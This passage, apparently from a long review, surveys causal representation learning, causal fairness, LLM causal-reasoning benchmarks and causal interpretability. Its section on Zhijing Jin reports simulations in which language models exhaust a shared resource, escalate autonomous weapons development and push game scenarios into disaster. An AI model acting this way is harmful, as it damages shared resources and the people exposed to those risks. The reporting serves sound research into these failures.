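Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, tried to do without altered copies or extra environments. For voices recorded at a party, the ICM principle in its usual form implies that what people say is unrelated to the acoustics of the room. The group proved that one existing measure of this independence still accepts wrong solutions, so they added the condition that the speakers' positions should not be tuned to one another either.

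In mathematical terms, the vector ∂f/∂sᵢ describes how source i affects all the recordings, and the condition requires these vectors to be perpendicular. The absolute determinant of the matrix J that they form must then equal the product of their lengths:

|det J| = ∏ᵢ ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖

The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) meet the condition, since the determinant and the product of the lengths are both 2. The vectors (2, 0) and (1, 1) fail, because the determinant is still 2 but the product of the lengths is about 2.83. The condition rules out a large class of false solutions, and using it as a penalty improved results in experiments. It does not help with the two Gaussians, though, because a rotation also consists of perpendicular vectors.

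*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) contains the most general of von Kügelgen's results. It assumes no particular formula for the causal mechanisms or for the function that mixes the latent variables into observations. The learner has several data sets that differ because of interventions on the latent variables, but does not know which variable changed in which data set.

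For two variables, an ordinary data set and one intervention on each variable are enough, provided that the mechanisms do not match by a special coincidence. For any larger number, the proof requires two different interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which data sets form a pair. The learner then recovers the variables and their causal graph, up to order and rescaling. The main assumptions are:

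- Each intervention affects one variable and cuts it off completely from its causes.
- The mixing function is smooth, invertible and free of noise, and it is the same in every data set.
- The learner knows the number of latent variables.
- Causal influences along different paths do not cancel out.
- The ratio between the two intervened distributions of a variable always rises or always falls.

The proof divides the probability density of one data set in a pair by that of the other. Everything they share cancels, including the unknown mixing function, and only the mechanism that changed is left. For the two Gaussians, the ratio is ½·exp(3z1²/8), which contains z1 but not z2. In the rotated coordinates it would depend on both y1 and y2, which is impossible if only one of them had changed. (This example does not quite meet the last condition, because the ratio falls and then rises. Shifting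 the mean of z1 would meet it.)

Because the scale of each variable remains arbitrary, the recovered model cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, but it preserves an information-based measure of the strength of each causal influence. The experiments were small. In 50 simulated systems with two latent variables, the model with the correct graph and interventions usually fitted new data best, and only that model recovered the variables. A further experiment used three latent variables.

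**Several soft changes at once.** Zhang's group objected that real changes are rarely so clean. RNA interference, for example, is a soft intervention because it alters a gene's activity without cutting the gene off from its causes. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allowed soft interventions on several unknown variables at once and still recovered the whole causal graph. The group had previously recovered only an undirected version of it.

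They had to give up some generality elsewhere. The mechanisms must have a particular form, such as an additive noise model with Gaussian noise, and the environments must vary a great deal. For a chain of three variables, just one of the two conditions on this variation requires nine environments. Von Kügelgen's theorem would require six, although with much cleaner interventions. Some variables also remain mixed with others. In the chain, the learner might recover the third variable only in a mixture with the second.

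### From a research programme to a subfield

Other groups were working on the same question. Ng and colleagues' comparison of results includes 2023 papers by Chandler Squires, by Kartik Ahuja, and by Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis, which place different restrictions on the interventions or the mixing. Several of these papers appeared before or alongside von Kügelgen's theorem.

The proofs have much in common. *Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon paper, derives many results in nonlinear ICA and causal representation learning within one framework. The framework's central quantity is the logarithm of a density ratio between two conditions, much like the ratio in von Kügelgen's proof.

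The field also gained its own meetings. The Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR) first met in 2022, with Schölkopf and Zhang among the editors of its proceedings. UAI hosted a workshop on causal representation learning in 2022, and NeurIPS hosted one in 2023. Some researchers now apply the identifiability results to other problems. For example, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies them to claims about the inner workings of language models.

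Locatello was at Amazon by 2021 and later started his group at ISTA, where he has continued working on the theory with his student Dingling Yao and others. Von Kügelgen and Peters have studied how to predict the effects of untried perturbations.

Mainstream machine learning has adopted less of this work. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), Li, Sun and colleagues, including Zhang, write that the two fields have developed separately, one driven by theory and the other by applications. In their view, causal researchers have concentrated on the structure they impose on a representation and paid too little attention to the task they train it on.

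### The light tunnel test

An identifiability theorem describes what one could learn from unlimited data if the theorem's assumptions held. Most researchers had tested their methods on artificial data generated to fit those assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used data from a real device, the light tunnel that Gamella had built with Peters and Bühlmann.

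The tunnel has a lamp with red, green and blue settings, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The five inputs (three colours and two filter angles) serve as the latent variables. The experimenters set these inputs, so they know the true values. The task is feasible, since a network trained with labels could reliably recover all five inputs from new images.

Gamella and colleagues tested three methods, each from a different branch of the field. Schölkopf co-authored the first, contrastive causal representation learning, which uses interventions. Locatello and von Kügelgen worked with Yao, the lead author, on the second, a multiview method that finds what different kinds of measurement have in common. The third, CITRIS, uses sequences over time and comes from a group mostly in Amsterdam. Gamella's team ran each method five times, on real data and on data from a noise-free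 simulator of the tunnel.

| Method and measure | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation with the true inputs (best: 1) | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph (best: 0) | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: R² with the matching input (best: 1) | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS: highest R² with a wrong input (best: 0) | 0.636 | 0.620 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well in simulation but failed on the real images. Its theory can allow for simple additive noise, but its software was written for noise-free data, and real cameras and lamps are noisy. CITRIS failed both in simulation and on the real images, so noise cannot be the main reason for its failure. The team had left out a step that the inventors of CITRIS used to choose between models, because that step requires the ground truth.

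The multiview method recovered the lamp's colours from the images and the light sensors, even though those sensors violate one of its assumptions. It did not recover the filter angles from the images and the angle sensors, even though the angle sensors meet the assumptions and report the angles almost directly. The same network could predict the angles from the images when trained with labels. Gamella and colleagues suspect that the angles are hard to learn by self-supervision because of how the images encode them.

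The experimenters chose the causal relations between the inputs, so the tunnel tests only how well methods handle a real mixing process. Success would not have proved that a method works elsewhere, but failure on such a simple device is more informative, particularly because the team had help from the developers of the first two methods and had already reproduced published results with all three.

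### Replies and the move into biology

The most direct response came from Locatello and his colleagues, whose discussions with the team led to a published correction. The correction, which did not change the main finding, clarifies that different inputs to the tunnel produce different images and fixes a mistaken statement about the score used for the multiview method.

Gamella and colleagues argue that the theory is quite advanced and that researchers should put more effort into reliable software. Later work partly supports them. *CausalVerse* (2025) is a set of realistic simulated images and videos with 3 to 129 latent variables. Researchers can use it to compare methods systematically, including when a method's assumptions hold only imperfectly. Li and colleagues then used CausalVerse to compare training tasks, such as reconstructing an image or filling in its missing parts. They found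 that the benefit of a causal constraint depended strongly on the task, which fits the suspicion about the filter angles.

*Beyond identifiability* (2026) addresses one of the remaining gaps in the theory, how to learn from limited data and few environments, but only for linear models. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) found that every standard measure of whether a method has recovered the true variables fails in at least one common setting.

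Biology seems a natural place to apply these methods, because laboratories can switch genes on or off and then measure thousands of cells. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) cites a 2025 ICLR conference paper on biomedical data that combine several kinds of measurement. Locatello's group has worked with biologists at ISTA on videos of ants.

Cell experiments rarely provide the interventions that the theorems require. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) points out that these experiments usually perturb only part of the underlying system. The existing guarantees may then not apply, and variation unrelated to the perturbation can dominate what a model learns. The paper proposes a method for partial interventions that does not assume every latent variable has been perturbed.

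## Niki Kilbertus and Zhijing Jin on fairness, language models and AI safety

Kilbertus and Jin both applied causal ideas to questions that are partly moral. Kilbertus started with algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and asked what makes such a decision discriminatory.

In 2017, most definitions of fairness were statistical. Demographic parity requires decisions to be independent of a protected attribute such as gender. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true outcome. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues argued that no statistical definition can settle whether a decision is fair, because fairness also depends on how the statistics came about. Their coauthors included Janzing, Schölkopf and Moritz Hardt. Hardt had co-invented equalized odds and later tested causal predictors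 with Nastl.

### Resolving variables and proxies

They began with a well-known case from Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for this their acceptance rate was slightly higher than men's. An invented example with 100 men and 100 women has the same pattern:

| Applicants | Department 1 | Department 2 | Overall |
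|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 of 75 admitted (60%) | 5 of 25 admitted (20%) | 50% |
| Women | 15 of 25 admitted (60%) | 15 of 75 admitted (20%) | 30% |

Here gender influences the choice of department, which influences admission. Kilbertus and his co-authors call a variable "resolving" if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if some path of arrows leads from the attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If department choice is resolving, this university's admissions show no unresolved discrimination. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects may refuse to call department choice resolving, and would then count the same admissions as discriminatory.

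Suppose a second university produces the same table by fraud. Its admissions office picks 50 men and 30 women because of their gender, then fills in the departments to match the table. Gender now affects the decision directly, so there is unresolved discrimination even if department choice is a resolving variable. Any formula applied to the table gives the same result for both universities.

Kilbertus and colleagues proved the general point with two artificial systems that produce identical statistics, though the best possible predictor discriminates in only one of them. Such an exact match rarely happens by chance, and causal researchers often assume it doesn't happen. But they argue that it can arise naturally when people design predictors.

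Proxies work the other way round. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute influences and that should not affect the decision, such as an applicant's name. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination if changing the proxy P by intervention never changes the distribution of predictions:

P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

Researchers cannot assign people a different race or gender, but they can change the name on an application.

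Leaving the proxy out of the data may not be enough. If interviewers take 5 points off when a name sounds foreign, the interview score is biased even if the predictor isn't given the name. The predictor needs the name to add the 5 points back. The correction must also use the causal effect of the name. The difference in average scores by name would include other effects of an applicant's background, such as schooling, and the predictor would correct for those too.

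Choosing between the two concepts is a judgement. A sceptic treats every path from gender to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a more lenient observer accepts every path that avoids a proxy.

Pearl had already analysed the Berkeley case in causal terms, and Matt Kusner and others proposed a related idea, "counterfactual fairness", in the same year.

### When the causal graph is wrong

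All these verdicts depend on an assumed causal graph, a limitation the 2017 paper acknowledges. People can disagree about which variables are resolving, and Kilbertus's thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), calls such labels "deliberate judgment calls". They can also disagree about which arrows exist, a factual question that data often don't settle.

In *Causal Humility* (2026), three standard search algorithms produced substantially different graphs from the same income data. In one graph, sex had a direct path to salary and race had no path to it. Another algorithm left many of the relevant arrows undetermined. The choice of graph could therefore change the conclusion about racial discrimination.

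Kilbertus's group has since proposed a way to work with many graphs at once. In *Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It*, Padh, Li and colleagues (2025) let the user list which arrows certainly exist and which certainly do not. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal graph without loops.) Their method then searches for the smallest and largest effect that any compatible graph would imply. The number of graphs soon becomes too large to check one by one, so the method uses the kind of gradient-based optimisation used to train neural networks.

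In simulations, the resulting range contained the true effect at least 97% of the time, but it was on average more than twice as wide as necessary. The group also tried the method on data about 747 infants, some of whom had received home visits from childcare specialists. The outcomes were simulated, so the group knew that the true effect of the visits on test scores was 4.7 points. Without prior knowledge of the graph, the method gave a range of 2.4 to 7.2.

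Padh and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes, though they concede that in practice there almost always are. Their method is for estimating effects in general. Researchers could use it to show that a conclusion about fairness holds under every plausible graph, but not to decide whether department choice excuses a gap in admissions. Others have developed fairness methods that account for uncertainty about the graph. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a predictor that needs only a partly known graph over groups of variables.

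Kilbertus now works mainly on systems that change over time. According to Helmholtz Munich, he won a European Research Council grant in 2025 for causal analysis of complex dynamical systems, with applications in climate science, healthcare and epidemic preparedness. He still does some work on fairness, including a 2026 paper he co-wrote on sequences of decisions.

### Two tests of causal reasoning

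In her doctoral work, Jin asked whether language models can reason about causes or only repeat what people have written about them. A model can learn from its training text that smoking causes cancer without being able to work out a causal relation for itself. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore used variables with no meaning. Their benchmark, Corr2Cause, began as an internship project at Meta, and Schölkopf was one of its supervisors.

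Each question lists the correlations among two to six variables, states that there are no hidden ones, and asks whether a causal claim follows. A question built from their templates might read like this: A correlates with C, and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Does A directly cause C? The answer takes three steps:

1. A and B are independent, so there is no arrow between them. Each must be linked to C.
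2. If C caused both A and B, they would correlate. They would also correlate in a chain, A → C → B or B → C → A.
3. The only graph left is A → C ← B, so the claim is valid.

If A and B instead correlated but became independent once C was known, the common-cause graph and both chains would fit. A causes C in only one of these three graphs, and the benchmark counts a claim as valid only if it holds in every graph that fits, so the answer would change.

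Fewer than one in six test questions have a valid claim, so a program that always answers "invalid" is right about 85% of the time. Jin's team therefore used the F1 score, which rewards finding the valid claims without labeling invalid ones as valid. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100, and random guessing scored 20.4. BART, an older model, scored highest of the 17 models, with 33.4.

Training on the benchmark raised one model's score to 94.7, but the score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims, and to 67.9 when they renamed the variables with letters from the other end of the alphabet. The model had learned the style of the questions at least as much as the reasoning. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, improved the results of five models without any training by prompting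 them to work through a standard causal discovery algorithm one step at a time.

CLadder, which Jin and others also released in 2023, adds numbers and everyday stories. Its yes-or-no questions cover all three levels of Pearl's ladder of causation: what is associated with what, what an intervention would do, and what would have happened if something had been different. A program generates each question from a causal graph and computes the answer. A model has to extract the graph from the text, choose the right formula and do the arithmetic.

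In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and tested old and new models on them. Guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

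### Reasoning or recall

The newest scores may be less impressive than they look. Clarke and colleagues also trained a random forest, a simple statistical model with no representation of causes, on features such as the first two probabilities in the text and the presence of words like "increase", and it scored 86.8%. Many CLadder questions about the effect of a treatment give the outcome rates with and without it. Comparing these rates is often misleading, as the Berkeley case shows, but in CLadder it nearly always gives the right answer.

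The team then removed the background and the causal graph from the questions. This should have made many of them unanswerable, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. With key probabilities removed, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely seen CLadder questions in training and learned their patterns.

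Their evidence for that explanation is weaker than their evidence against the benchmark. They could not inspect the training data, and a model could use common sense to beat chance on a question with missing numbers. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's score by 15 points, which suggests that it did some calculation. On a similar benchmark, CounterBench, every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50%, while the random forest reached 79.1%. The models' low scores may be due as much to CounterBench or the one-word prompt as to the models themselves.

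GPT-5.5 did about as well when CLadder questions used nonsense words or relations that contradict common sense, so recall of facts cannot explain the scores. But a high CLadder score does not distinguish causal reasoning from familiarity with the question format, and neither does a high Corr2Cause score from a model trained on similar questions.

Tests that require a whole analysis are harder to pass with a verbal shortcut. In one ranking from *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science, GPT-6 came first with a pass rate of 96.1%, and GPT-5.5 came eleventh with 81.0%.

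Jin has continued this line of work in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (2026), which she co-wrote with Sachan. The paper acknowledges Janzing's help.

### Jin's move to AI safety

Jin explains the link between causality and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) in Filan's podcast episode *Zhijing Jin on LLMs, Causality, and Multi-Agent Systems*. In her view, much safety work has two steps. The first is "knowing the consequences of your actions", which requires causal inference. The second is "a moral module added on top of it", which judges what those consequences mean for other people. Causal methods can also help researchers find which parts of a model, or of its training, produce a behaviour.

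Jin's best-known safety experiments mainly concern how language models make decisions. GovSim (2024), which she worked on with Giorgio Piatti, Schölkopf and others, puts language models in a simulated village with a shared resource. Each month the agents decide how much to harvest, discuss the results in a simulated town meeting, and then reflect and plan. In a simplified example, a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock doubles each month up to that limit. Five villagers can take 10 tonnes each indefinitely, but if they take 20 each, the lake is empty in the first month.

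Many of the models had a survival rate of 0%, meaning that they always used up the resource before the simulated year ended. Jin told Filan that these included models trained for safety. According to EuroSafe AI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a page on her lab's research, agents that used moral reasoning did significantly better. The page also describes a 2025 study, again with Schölkopf, in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated less well than conventional ones.

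In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied single decisions with higher stakes. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries from a catalogue of AI risks into stories, each with the structure of one of six classic games from game theory. In one story, two rival states choose whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each gains an advantage if it alone builds them, but both are worse off if both do. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons, while Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up their development.

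The first version had 2,009 scenarios, and models reached the best joint outcome in 62% of cases. The revised version has 1,535 scenarios, and the rate is 61%, averaged over 15 models that each played against a copy of itself.

| Game | The players' problem | Best joint outcome reached |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each gains by defecting, but both lose if both do | 47% |
| Battle of the Sexes | They want to match but prefer different options | 47% |
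| Stag Hunt | Cooperation pays best, but only if both cooperate | 57% |
| Chicken | Disaster follows if neither gives way | 77% |
| Coordination | They only need to match | 80% |
| No Conflict | Their interests agree | 100% |

The average covers large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 87% and Qwen3 30B only 33%. More capable models were not consistently more cooperative. Presentation also affected how models behaved. When the researchers removed the story from the Prisoner's Dilemma and left only the payoffs, models defected about 91% of the time.

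The team also added institutions to the scenarios. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player raised the share of best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, however, models often pressed ahead when told that the other side would give way, and the share of games that ended in disaster rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. These institutions existed only as extra text in the prompt, so the results indicate how models respond to descriptions of institutions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

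Corr2Cause and CLadder use causal graphs to generate questions and determine the answers. GovSim and GT-HarmBench use simulation and game theory, without causal models. GT-HarmBench states the consequences of each choice, so it requires little causal inference.

The funding has changed along with the subject. Jin and colleagues list German, Swiss and American research funders for Corr2Cause, and Jin also had doctoral fellowships from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, which both support work on AI risk. Cobben and colleagues list some of the same German funding, along with Schmidt Sciences, the Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation.

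### Causal claims about a model's internals

Causal methods have a more direct use in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Jin told Filan that neuroscientists usually learn what a brain region does from patients with brain damage, while researchers can switch off any part of a language model.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* argues that researchers often claim more than such experiments support. One of its examples is a model that refuses harmful requests:

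- **Association:** If an internal pattern predicts refusals, researchers can read refusal from that part of the model. They cannot yet say that this part produces it.
- **Intervention:** If replacing the pattern changes how often the model refuses, the pattern affects refusals under the conditions tested. It may not be the only mechanism, and the result may not hold for new kinds of prompt.
- **Counterfactual:** A claim that a particular change would have made the model refuse one specific request needs still stronger evidence.

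Identifiability is a separate requirement, because several explanations may fit the same evidence. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, describe a model's activity with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers may find these features easy to interpret, but a different set could fit equally well. The paper cites Locatello's impossibility result and recommends causal representation learning as a remedy. For example, pairs of texts that differ in only some respects can help separate concepts. But if the mood and topic of the texts always change together, researchers cannot tell from the data which feature stands for which.

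The paper clearly draws on ideas from Schölkopf's department, but its authors are less closely connected to the department. Two of the six, Wieland Brendel and Patrik Reizinger, list the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems among their affiliations. This makes them Schölkopf's colleagues at the institute but does not show that either belonged to his department. The other four list institutions in Canada and the United States.

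Some interpretability researchers prefer a pragmatic approach, judging a method by whether it improves something measurable. The paper argues that causal analysis can help predict when such an improvement will carry over to new conditions. This is reasonable but needs testing on real language models, since methods with identifiability guarantees have already struggled with the much simpler light tunnel.
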